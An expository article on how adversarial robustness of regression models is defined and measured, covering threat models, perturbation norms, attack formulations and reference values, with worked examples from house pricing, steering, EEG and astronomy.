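# Perturbation constraints in measuring the adversarial robustness of regression models

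## What counts as an attack on a model that predicts a number?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving sound predictions when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which assign inputs to discrete categories, such as spam or not spam. Regression models instead predict continuous values, such as a price, a steering angle or the position of a pedestrian two seconds from now. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Nguyen and Raff (2018) surveyed earlier work in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* and found surprisingly little on regression, most of it limited to special cases such as linear models.

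Take a model that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area, its distance from the nearest station and the age of the building. (The numbers are invented.) Put the inputs on a common scale, where 0 is the average flat and one unit means 20 square metres, 500 metres or 15 years. In thousands of euros, let the model be

f(x) = 300 + 40 · area − 25 · distance − 10 · age

so that an average flat comes out at €300,000. Now the seller overstates the floor area by 6 square metres and puts the station 200 metres closer than it is. On the common scale this is the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), and the estimate rises to €322,000. Had the seller put the station 200 metres further away, the two misstatements would have nearly cancelled out, and the estimate would have risen by only €2,000. The inputs move equally far in both cases. What the attacker gains comes from choosing the direction, and an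 adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen in this way, to make the prediction as wrong, or as different, as possible. In an image with many thousands of pixels, changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift.

### Why a classifier is easier to judge

Suppose a lender runs the same three inputs through a classifier that labels each flat as worth more or less than €310,000. The misstatement worth €22,000 flips the label and the one worth €2,000 does not, so it is clear from the decision boundary that only the first attack succeeded.

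Unlike a classifier, a model that estimates prices has no decision boundary. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) write in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." They point out that this makes the attacker's job simpler in one respect. A perturbation can change a classifier's internal scores a lot without changing the label, if it pushes the input away from the boundary, whereas an attacker of a regression model only has to move the output as far as possible. The evaluator's job is harder, because almost any change to the input moves the output somewhat, and someone has to decide how much movement counts as harmful. That amount is the output tolerance, τ. A buyer might set it at €5,000, while a bank with a large portfolio might set it lower.

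The evaluator also can't avoid the choice by requiring that the prediction not change at all. That requirement is reasonable for a classifier under small perturbations, and several methods for proving classifiers robust rely on it. Nguyen and Raff object that a regression model's output has to respond to its input, because a flat that really is 6 square metres larger is worth more. A model that predicted €300,000 for every flat would be immune to attack, but it would be useless for valuing flats.

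*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) reports attacks on steering models differently for classification and regression. For classification, it divides the recorded angles into "straight", "left" and "right" using a threshold of 0.15 on the scaled angle, which puts 70% of the images in the "straight" class. It can then report a success rate for attacks, which reached 100% when changes to the image were unlimited. For regression, it reports a distribution of errors and examples such as a predicted angle that moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. Whether a two-degree change matters depends on the speed and the road, which the model's output doesn't include.

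Later work on steering has dealt with this in different ways. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) reports success rates at several thresholds, while *UniAda* (2026) reports the mean steering error, for instance 25.6 degrees against one driving model, and leaves the reader to choose τ. Either is defensible, but a success rate for a regression attack means little without its threshold, since a lower τ counts more of the same perturbed images as successes.

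### The 2013 formulation

The usual starting point in the literature is a problem posed by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were not the first to fool a learned model (NIST traces attacks on linear spam filters to 2004), but they showed that deep image classifiers were easy to manipulate, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". Their attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label of the attacker's choice:

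minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is an image of m pixel values, C is the classifier, t is the chosen label and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The last condition keeps every pixel in its valid range. The answer is a distance that measures robustness, since the further an attacker has to move the image, the more robust the classifier is on it.

The measure fails when the label t is replaced with a price. For the flat model, the shortest perturbation that shifts the estimate by s thousand euros has length s / 48.2, where 48.2 is the Euclidean length of the weights (40, −25, −10). A shift of €1,000 takes a perturbation of length 0.02, a shift of €22,000 takes 0.46 and a shift of €100,000 takes 2.07. Each of these perturbations solves the 2013 problem for some t. The required length falls to zero as t approaches the original estimate, so "the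 smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong" has no definite value until we specify how large an error counts as wrong.

*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) addresses a further difficulty with optical flow models, which predict a motion vector for every pixel between two video frames. Forcing such a model to output one particular field of vectors would take much larger perturbations than changing a label does, and it is unclear whether the model can produce that field at all. The evaluator can control the size of the perturbation, so the paper sets a bound on it and defines a strong attack as one that finds the most destructive perturbation under that bound. Much work on regression does the same, though researchers write the objective in several ways.

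### Goal, knowledge and capability

A bound on the perturbation is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which deals mainly with classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state all three so that claims of robustness are falsifiable. If a developer claims that a model is robust but names no threat model, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one could, such as replacing the input altogether.

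The distance bound is part of the attacker's capability. Carlini and colleagues write it as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the perturbed input, D is a distance measure and ε is the radius, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. They justify the bound by assuming that a small change to the input does not change the true class. This assumption is less reliable for regression because the true value may also shift slightly, so the choice of reference value (what the prediction is compared with) needs separate treatment.

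Nguyen and Raff give a complete threat model for regression. The attacker tries to maximise the squared error between the recorded label and the prediction on the perturbed input, and knows the model, its weights and the training data. The attacker may shift every normalised input feature by up to 0.1, with no other restriction. Nguyen and Raff concede in a footnote that the perturbation may have changed the true response, but assume for simplicity that it has not. One of their datasets holds house prices in the Boston area, with 13 inputs per record. There, the attacker resembles the seller of the flat, but can change all 13 inputs and knows exactly how the model weighs them.

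If any of these parts changes, so does the measured robustness. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that for robots and vehicles, success rates under different threat models or objectives measure different risks and so are not directly comparable.

Capability also covers when the attacker acts. NIST separates evasion, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The seller who misdescribes one flat commits evasion, while someone who plants false sales in the training records commits poisoning and may distort the estimates for a whole district. The radius ε describes evasion, where the model stays fixed and only the input changes. Poisoning needs other limits, such as the share of training records that the attacker controls.

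### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To say that a perturbation is "within ε" one needs a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The usual rules come from one family, the p-norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, with p = 1 the sum of the absolute changes, and as p grows without limit it becomes the largest single change. The seller's perturbation, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), has these sizes:

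| Measure | What it takes | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes, 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 |

With a radius of 0.4, the seller's trick is allowed under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2 or ℓ1. Suppose the seller also understates the building's age by 6 years, which is −0.4 on the common scale. The ℓ∞ size stays at 0.4, so the ℓ∞ constraint still allows the attack. The ℓ2 size rises to 0.64, the ℓ1 size to 1.1 and the ℓ0 count to 3.

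Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every change should double a norm but doesn't alter the number of changed entries. An ℓ0 bound also doesn't limit how much each entry can change. A seller who may alter two entries by any amount can claim a floor area of a thousand square metres, so an ℓ0 bound is usually needed along with a valid range for each entry.

The suitable measure depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ bound on an image means that no pixel changes by more than ε, while a count of changes may make more sense for inputs that are only ever 0 or 1. The size of a distance also depends on the scale. Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, on which turning a greyscale pixel from fully off to fully on is a change of 1. On the common 8-bit scale, the same change is 255. Readers therefore need the scale to interpret a radius, just as they need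 the threshold to interpret a success rate.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute how the output responds to each input. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see the predictions. NIST also describes grey-box attackers, who fall between the two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters.

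White-box tests, which give the attacker the model's full parameters, are the norm even though few real attackers have them. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), these tests are standard because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. Keeping the parameters secret is weak protection, because perturbations often transfer from one model to another. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), Meng, Lin and colleagues attacked models that estimate a quantity from recordings of brain activity. Perturbations they built on a model they knew also worked against unknown models.

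Some black-box attacks on classifiers need only the final label and search for the point where it changes. Regression models have no such label, so *DTP-Attack* (2026), an attack on models that predict the paths of road users, creates a boundary instead. The attacker chooses an error measure and a threshold, and an input counts as adversarial or not depending on which side of the threshold its error falls. The tolerance τ is therefore used in the search as well as in the scoring afterwards.

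Knowing the model is also different from knowing the right answer. In the standard regression attack in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), the attacker sees the true output before choosing the perturbation. This is plausible for the seller of a flat, who may well know what it is worth, but not for someone interfering with a weather forecast, who cannot know tomorrow's temperature.

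### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack pushes the prediction towards a value the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack only makes the error large. Meng and colleagues ran targeted attacks designed to shift the output by a predetermined amount. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) reformulates attacks built for classifiers to target models that rate the emotions in a piece of music. Its untargeted version drives the ratings as far as possible from the human annotations, and can stop early once the error passes a preset limit.

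Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack on a classifier as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. A regression model has no finite list of wrong answers to try. But if it predicts a single number, that number can only go up or down, so the evaluator can search once in each direction and keep the larger deviation. Optical flow models predict two numbers for every pixel, which leaves too many directions to search this way.

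The distinction also determines what counts as failure. In the *UniAda* experiments, the attacker wanted the car to steer right and accelerate. Against one of the driving models, every competing method sometimes pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the researchers counted those cases as failed attacks. If the attacker had only wanted the car off its course, a hard swerve to the left would have counted as a success.

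## How is the attacker's goal written as a constrained problem?

The seller of the flat gained €22,000 with a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5. A seller who knew the model's weights could have changed each input in proportion to its weight, and either gained €24,100 with the same length or gained the same €22,000 with a length of only 0.46. These improvements solve two different problems, because the attacker can maximize the harm for a fixed perturbation size or minimize the perturbation size for a fixed harm.

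An attacker wants a perturbation that stays under a size limit and exceeds a minimum harm. Balda and colleagues prove, for a linear approximation of a classifier, that no perturbation does both if the size limit is too small relative to the slope of the classifier's scores. They therefore keep one requirement as a constraint and optimise the other. Either choice has a drawback, as Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) note in another paper, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*. A perturbation of bounded size may leave the label unchanged, while one that is sure to change the label may be large enough for people to notice.

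### Four formulations

Let r be the reference value (for now, the prediction on the original input), and let E(δ) = |f(x + δ) − r| be the error that a perturbation δ causes. Let t be the attacker's chosen value, and let λ be the weight of the penalty on the perturbation's size. All four problems also require x + δ to be a valid input.

| Formulation | Problem | Question it answers | Number it reports |
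|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | maximise E(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | How wrong can the prediction get within this radius? | worst-case deviation D(ε), in units of the output |
| Smallest perturbation | minimise ‖δ‖ subject to E(δ) ≥ τ | How far must the input move before the error is harmful? | a distance, in units of the input |
| Target | minimise the distance from f(x + δ) to t, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | How close to a chosen value can the attacker bring the prediction? | the distance still left to t |
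| Penalty | maximise E(δ) − λ‖δ‖ | Which perturbation is best if size has a price? | an error and a size, neither set in advance |

Regression work usually uses the fixed-radius problem. The theoretical study *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) measures squared-error risk under the worst perturbation in a ball of fixed radius and calls this measure widely adopted. At radius zero it reduces to the ordinary risk, so the same measure covers accuracy with and without an attacker. Applied work also fixes the radius. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) attacks steering models at several values of ε and compares their mean squared errors. It reports that adding attention modules, which let a network weight some parts of an image more than others, improved robustness by up to 54% on one network and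 56% on another.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posed a smallest-perturbation problem with a wrong label in place of the tolerance τ. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on classifiers, calls the problems in the first two rows of the table "fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm". Measuring distance separately for each input variable can also show differences that a single overall distance would hide. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) trains regression models against a simulated adversary and reports how far that adversary moved each variable. In a wine-quality dataset, residual sugar moved most, while chlorides needed little change.

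### How the radius and the tolerance are linked

Write ε*(τ) for the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error of at least τ. For a continuous model and a closed feasible set,

ε*(τ) ≤ ε exactly when D(ε) ≥ τ.

A closed set includes its edge, so a perturbation of size exactly ε is allowed. The set must also be bounded, which it is under any p-norm limit.

To prove the link in one direction, suppose that a perturbation of size at most ε causes an error of τ. The worst perturbation in the feasible set causes at least as much error, so D(ε) ≥ τ. Conversely, suppose that D(ε) ≥ τ. A continuous function reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set, so some perturbation of size at most ε causes the error D(ε). The smallest perturbation that causes an error of at least τ is therefore no larger than ε.

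The conditions exclude some models used in practice, such as decision trees, whose predictions change in jumps. Suppose a tree raises the price of a flat by €10,000 as soon as the area is overstated by more than 0.1 on the common scale. At exactly 0.1 the prediction does not change, so D(0.1) = 0. Any larger overstatement causes the jump, so there is no smallest one that does. If an evaluator reports 0.1 as the smallest harmful perturbation, the attack fails at the reported radius.

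For example, the continuous model f(x) = x² predicts 1 at x = 1. A radius of 0.1 allows inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, which give predictions from 0.81 to 1.21. The largest deviation is a rise of 0.21, so D(0.1) = 0.21. Conversely, if the tolerance is set at 0.21, the input must reach √1.21 = 1.1 for the prediction to rise by that much. This is a change of 0.1, as the link implies.

Lowering the prediction by 0.21 takes a larger change, about 0.111, because the input has to drop to √0.79, or about 0.889. An attacker limited to a radius of 0.1 can therefore raise the prediction by 0.21 but can't lower it by that much. An untargeted test reports only the smaller distance, 0.1. No perturbation can lower the prediction by more than 1, because x² is never negative. If the attacker needs a larger fall than that, the smallest-perturbation problem has no solution, and the evaluator should report this rather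 than the largest distance the search tried.

Balda and colleagues' linear approximation does not capture the asymmetry between raising and lowering the output. They replace the model with its slope at the original input, which for a model with several outputs is a matrix called the Jacobian. The worst-case deviation then grows in proportion to ε, and the solutions to the fixed-radius and smallest-perturbation problems differ only in length, not direction. At x = 1 the slope of x² is 2, so the approximation gives a deviation of 0.20 for a radius of 0.1, close to the true 0.21. It also gives a distance of 0.105 for changing the output by 0.21 in either direction, while the true distances are 0.100 for an increase and 0.111 for a decrease. These estimates get worse as the radius grows and the curve bends away from the line.

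### From one input to a test set

Evaluators usually want a figure for a whole test set. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the link to obtain one for classifiers. They search for the smallest perturbation that changes each input's predicted label, then plot the share of inputs whose smallest perturbation is larger than each radius. That share is the model's accuracy under attack at that radius, so one set of searches yields the whole curve.

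For regression, an evaluator can fix either the tolerance τ or the radius ε. Fixing τ and finding the smallest harmful perturbation for each test input gives a list of distances, from which the evaluator can read the attack's success rate at every radius. Fixing ε and finding D(ε) for each input gives a list of deviations, which shows the success rate at every tolerance. It is better to fix the limit that is known. A bank that knows it can absorb an error of €5,000, but not how much sellers will misstate their data, should look for the smallest perturbations. An engineer who knows a sensor's noise limits, but not yet what error the rest of the system can tolerate, should fix the radius.

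The full curve also shows whether a ranking of models holds at more than one radius. Suppose one model's worst-case deviation is 2ε + ε², as for x² at x = 1, and another's is 2.2ε. The first model is slightly more robust at a radius of 0.1, where the deviations are 0.21 and 0.22, but less robust at 0.5, where they are 1.25 and 1.10. Scionis and colleagues found such reversals among real classifiers. When they moved the radius away from a benchmark's reference value, 17 defended models on one image dataset shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

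All of this assumes that the search finds the true optimum, which it rarely can for a neural network. Scionis and colleagues point out that any distance an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest one. In the fixed-radius problem, any deviation an attack finds is only a lower limit on D(ε). In both problems, a weak search therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Attacking estimates from brain signals

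In 2019, Meng and colleagues gave an early regression version of the smallest-perturbation problem. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that raises a prediction by at least a set amount, which here is τ:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) ≥ r + τ

The experiments used two sets of brain recordings. The models estimated drowsiness from recordings of 15 people in a driving experiment, with about 1,000 samples per person, and reaction time from recordings of 17 people responding to a visual signal. On both datasets, the attacks targeted ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 nodes. Each model was trained either on the test person's own data or on everyone else's, and τ was set at 0.2.

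They tried two search methods, one based on optimisation and one that takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient. As a control, they added random noise about as large as the largest perturbations from the two attacks. The results below are for drowsiness models trained on other people's data.

| Attack | Ridge: mean prediction | Ridge: ℓ2 size | Network: mean prediction | Network: ℓ2 size |
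|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0 | 0.237 | 0 |
| Optimisation | 0.450 | 0.87 | 0.437 | 0.40 |
| Gradient sign | 0.479 | 2.69 | 0.497 | 1.34 |
| Random noise | 0.250 | 2.80 | 0.237 | 1.49 |

Both attacks succeeded on close to 100% of samples in all settings, and random noise never did. The optimisation attack raised the mean prediction by almost exactly 0.2, as a solution to the smallest-perturbation problem should, since any further shift would require a larger perturbation. The gradient-sign attack overshot, and its perturbations were about three times as large. Part of that gap arises because Meng and colleagues compared the attacks by ℓ2 size, which only the optimisation attack minimises directly. The gradient-sign attack instead limits the change to each entry, which is an ℓ∞ limit.

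Measured by distance, ridge regression is more robust here, because the optimisation attack had to move its inputs about twice as far. The order reverses on the reaction-time data, again with models trained on other people, where the distance is 0.47 for ridge regression and 0.53 for the network, so neither type of model is more robust in general.

The choice of 0.2 for τ is also questionable, because it has no stated connection to the size of shift that would put a driver in harm's way. Before any attack, the models' typical error (the root mean squared error) was between 0.13 and 0.24, so a shift of 0.2 is about as large as their ordinary errors. A shift that an attacker can repeat at will is still more dangerous than an intermittent error of the same size.

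The direction of the shift is a bigger limitation. Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a drowsy driver appear alert, which means lowering the estimate, but their experiments raise it. They note that the problem can be stated in the same way for a fall "without loss of generality". This is true of the formula, but the perturbation needed for a fall can differ in size from the one needed for a rise, as x² shows. The study therefore does not show how small a perturbation would hide a driver's drowsiness.

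Later work on brain signals paid more attention to whether an attacker could deliver the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, points out that attackers may need the exact start time of a recording and a different perturbation for each electrode channel. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes universal perturbations, which are easier to use because one pattern works on many recordings. It also compares ways of detecting altered signals. Regression has remained a side topic here too, and more recent robustness tests, such as those in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026), are about classification.

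### Aiming at a chosen value

An attacker whose goal is to raise a prediction by at least 0.2 is free to overshoot. In the target problem, the attacker wants one particular value, so overshooting counts as a miss. If the model is continuous and has a single output, the evaluator can solve the problem for any target by finding the lowest and highest reachable predictions, because every value between them is also reachable. For example, within a radius of 0.1 around x = 1, the predictions of x² cover every value from 0.81 to 1.21. An attacker who wants 1.1 can reach it exactly, but one who wants 1.5 can get no closer than 1.21, which is 0.29 away.

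*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) applies the target problem to models that predict a probability distribution over possible values. In its simplest test, the data come from a linear relation with two inputs and weights of −1 and 2, and the attacker wants the mean prediction to be 3. If the model has learned those weights, an input with a prediction of 0 must move by 3/√5, or about 1.34, to reach that target. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker can raise the prediction only to about 1.12.

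Arce and colleagues also let the attacker choose an entire target distribution. The attacker minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the target and the model's prediction. This covers attacks that change how certain the model appears, for instance by making an unreliable estimate look reliable. The error E(δ) in the other formulations doesn't capture such an attack if the central prediction stays the same.

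The problem is harder for models with many outputs, because the reachable predictions no longer form an interval. *FABLE* (2025) attacks weather forecasts by minimising the distance between the model's forecast and a false one written by the attacker, while keeping the inputs within ε of the originals. If the distance stays large, the model may be robust, the search may have been poor, or, as with optical flow, the model may be unable to produce the target.

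### Why a penalty does not set the bound

Gradient methods are easiest to run without constraints, so researchers often replace the size limit with a weighted penalty in the objective. Meng and colleagues did this in their optimisation attack. They ran the search at nine different weights, raising or lowering the weight depending on whether the last run had reached τ, and kept the smallest perturbation that did. They used the penalty to solve a constrained problem, and a perturbation still had to reach τ to count. If an evaluator instead reports the result from a single weight, the perturbation may miss τ or be larger than necessary.

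In the earlier example of x² at x = 1, with valid inputs from 0 to 2, suppose the attacker maximises E(δ) − λ|δ|. The best perturbation is 1, the largest the range allows, for any weight λ below 3, and 0 for any weight above 3. No weight produces the perturbation of 0.1 that solves the fixed-radius problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the same for another small problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, where every weight leads to one end of the range or the other. The paper is about constraints on training neural networks, but the result depends only on the shape of the functions. If the trade-off curve lies on the worse side of the straight line joining its ends, a weighted sum skips the points in between.

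A penalty on the squared size works better here. With a weight of 11, the best perturbation of x² is exactly 0.1, so an evaluator could tune the weight to get the intended radius. A second model, 2x², responds twice as strongly to every change. With the same weight, its best perturbation is 0.22, because the attacker gains more error for the same penalty. The penalty attack causes errors of 0.21 on the first model and 0.99 on the second, a ratio of nearly five. At a common radius of 0.1, the errors are 0.21 and 0.42. The second model is twice as sensitive, and the penalty exaggerates the difference by perturbing that model more.

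Ramirez and colleagues give a general reason for this. A weight sets the rate at which one quantity trades against another, and the resulting level depends on the scale and shape of both. Weights therefore rarely carry over from one model to the next, and finding the right one takes trial and error. In their example, finding a weight that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero took seven training runs. A radius, by contrast, has the units of the input and means the same for every model. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and a developer who only wants failures to study loses little by using one. Comparing two models requires a common bound, or at least the size of the perturbation reported next to each error.

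### Fog in place of a norm

In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) combined a minimum deviation in the predicted steering angle with a penalty on appearance. They wanted perturbations that occur in nature, so they trained an image generator to turn sunny road scenes into foggy ones and rewarded it for changing the predicted angle. The goal was a deviation of at least τ = 0.5 radians, or about 30 degrees. Instead of a norm, they proposed "task-perceptual similarity", meaning that a person would steer the same way in both images.

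The usual kind of norm bound would exclude this fog. The mean squared difference between clear and foggy images was about 3,000, or a typical change of 55 levels per pixel on the 8-bit scale. Yet a driver on a straight road should still go straight in the fog, which is good evidence that a small norm is not the only sensible limit.

The training objective is a weighted sum of the image-quality loss (weight 0.8) and τ − deviation (weight 0.2), so neither requirement is strictly enforced. Since τ is a constant in this sum, changing it does not change which generator is best, and the reward for deviation continues past 0.5 radians. Meng and colleagues avoided this by using a loss that drops to zero once the prediction has shifted far enough. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report different image quality and training times for τ = 0, 0.5 and 1, but the formula as printed doesn't explain these differences,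 which may come from variation between training runs or from a detail of the code.

On average, the adversarial fog moved the steering angle predicted by the AutoPilot model 1.09 radians more than fog from a generator trained without the steering reward did. For the Comma AI model, the difference was 0.76 radians. The effect varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.7. Retraining on adversarial fog reduced the deviation on foggy test images from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for the Comma AI model. The study tested the retrained models only on fog made by the same method.

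The evidence that the images stayed within the intended limit is weak. Ten participants compared the fog with photographs of real fog, and on average about 48% found it realistic enough. The researchers asked about realism and image quality but not about which way a person would steer, although their definition of similarity depends on it.

The study also contains a real example of the penalty problem. With a second type of generator, Machiraju and Balasubramanian used the same weight, 0.07, against both steering models. The mean squared difference between the foggy and clear images was 3,292 for AutoPilot and 2,327 for the Comma AI model. The extra deviations were 1.31 and 0.58 radians, respectively. AutoPilot may have deviated more because it is less robust or because the fog in its images was heavier, and these averages can't separate the two explanations.

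*UniAda* went back to a norm bound but made the attack harder in another way, by using one perturbation for all the images in a driving record. It reports the mean errors and the share of images on which the error exceeds each of four thresholds. The steering error exceeded 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. *AD²* (2026) runs its tests in simulated traffic instead of on recorded images, so each wrong command changes what the camera sees next. It scores the attack by traffic infractions and by how much of the route the car completes, rather than by steering deviation. A brief swerve that the car corrects in time therefore counts for less than a small, steady drift into another lane.

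## Against which value should the error be measured?

Every formulation except the target problem needs a reference value r, and the model's prediction on the original input is only one candidate. When the input of a regression model changes, the correct output may change too. For example, if a flat really gains floor area, the prediction should change with the correct output. Researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish such justified changes from harmful ones. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) still states that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack.

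Let g(x) be the true value at input x, and f(x) the model's prediction. An evaluator can compare the attacked prediction, f(x + δ), with any of three reference values:

- the original label, which is the recorded outcome for x (equal to g(x) if the record contains no noise)
- the original prediction, f(x)
- the true value at the perturbed input, g(x + δ)

Only the third moves with the perturbation.

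### A perfect model and a constant one

Suppose the true relation is g(x) = 3x, the input is 1 and the radius is 0.1. The attacker can choose any input from 0.9 to 1.1, and the true value over that range runs from 2.7 to 3.3. Four models then have these worst-case deviations:

| Model | Against the original label, 3 | Against the original prediction | Against the true value at the perturbed input |
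|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (perfect) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3x + 0.2 (biased) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 6 − 3x (reversed) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At an input of 1.1, the perfect model correctly predicts 3.3, which is 0.3 away from both the original label and the original prediction. The constant model still predicts 3, which is 0.3 too low. The first two references therefore give the perfect model an error of 0.3 and the constant model an error of zero, while the third reverses these errors.

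The reversed model is right at x = 1, but its prediction falls when the true value rises. Measured against either of the first two references, it looks exactly as robust as the perfect model. Those two references differ for the biased model, whose predictions are always 0.2 too high. The error measured against the original label includes this ordinary error as well as the shift that the attack causes, while the error measured against the original prediction includes only the shift.

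There is a limit to how far the columns can differ. Let T(ε) be the furthest that the true value can move within the radius, which is 0.3 here. For any perturbation,

|f(x + δ) − g(x + δ)| ≤ |f(x + δ) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x + δ)|

and the last term is at most T(ε). The same inequality holds with g(x) and g(x + δ) swapped, so moving from a noise-free label to the true value at the perturbed input changes the worst-case deviation by at most T(ε). By the same reasoning, moving from the label to the original prediction changes it by at most the model's error on the original input. If both amounts are far below the tolerance τ, the evaluator can use whichever reference is easiest to compute.

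### The same three choices for classifiers

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three references in the literature on classifiers and named each one. A "corrupted instance" attack succeeds if the prediction differs from the true label of the original input. A "prediction change" attack succeeds if the prediction differs from the one made for the original input, and they place the work of Szegedy and colleagues in this category. An "error region" attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong for the perturbed input. They note that all three definitions extend to other loss functions, which would include the squared error common in regression.

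The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree when no perturbation within the radius changes the true label. The prediction-change definition agrees with them too if the classifier was right on the original input. Both conditions can hold when the original and perturbed images look the same to a person. In regression, the first condition fails wherever the true relation has a slope.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that a successful attack produces a wrong answer. A classifier that is always right has no adversarial risk under this definition, but it can have a large risk under the other two.

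Diochnos and colleagues also worked out an example in which the definitions give very different results. Each input is a string of bits, and its true label is 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The classifier predicts using a learned list, which may be wrong. Suppose the true list has 2 bits and the learned list has 100. In a random string, about half of those 100 bits are 0, so changing the prediction takes about 50 flips, and the classifier looks very robust. But an attacker who sets the 2 bits on the true list to 1 changes the true label to 1 while the prediction stays at 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average distance to an error is at most 3 flips in such a case. The constant model fails in the same way. A standard learning algorithm called FIND-S produces overlong lists for many true lists, so this failure can occur with ordinary training.

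*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) measures error against the original label but counts only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Earlier work had concluded that a classifier can't be both highly accurate and highly robust. Suggala and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the usual definition of adversarial risk, which penalises a classifier for changing its answer when the true label changes. They prove that, with their restriction, any classifier minimising a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is as accurate as possible.

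The restriction to perturbations that leave the true value unchanged doesn't carry over directly to regression. With g(x) = 3x, every change to the input changes the true value, so there would be no perturbations to test. With several inputs, some perturbations remain, because changes to different inputs can cancel out.

### Hogg's criteria for the natural sciences

The astronomer David W. Hogg built a definition on such cancelling changes. He was interested in models that estimate a star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition from its spectrum, the brightness of its light at each wavelength. His blog post *finding adversarial examples* (2019) objected that image researchers recognise a successful attack by looking at the pictures and saying "yikes". He wanted an algorithm to identify directions in the data that have no physical importance. He still had no clear definition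 of success that November, when he wrote *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019).

Ten days later he proposed one in *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019). Let v be the gradient that a scientist expects from physics, meaning the direction in the data along which the true value rises fastest. An attack succeeds if the perturbation meets three criteria:

1. Its ℓ2 size is small.
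2. It is orthogonal to v, so the true value should stay roughly the same.
3. It changes the prediction much more than an equally long move along v would.

Suppose the true price of a flat follows the earlier formula, with weights of 40, −25 and −10, and a second model has learned 50, −15 and −10 instead. A flat that is 5 square metres larger and 200 metres further from the station differs by δ = (0.25, 0.4, 0). Its true price is the same, because the two effects are €10,000 each and cancel out. The second model raises its estimate by €6,500. However, a move of the same length along the expected gradient would raise its estimate by €24,200, so the attack fails the third criterion.

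A bank with a tolerance of €5,000 would still consider a €6,500 error harmful. For a linear model, the third criterion requires the learned gradient to be nearly perpendicular to the expected one, but in this example they are only about 15 degrees apart. The criterion therefore detects models that rely mostly on irrelevant features but misses milder mistakes. The criteria also can't detect the flaw in the constant model, whose prediction never changes. They avoid penalizing correct sensitivity, but still reward a model whose prediction stays the same when it should change.

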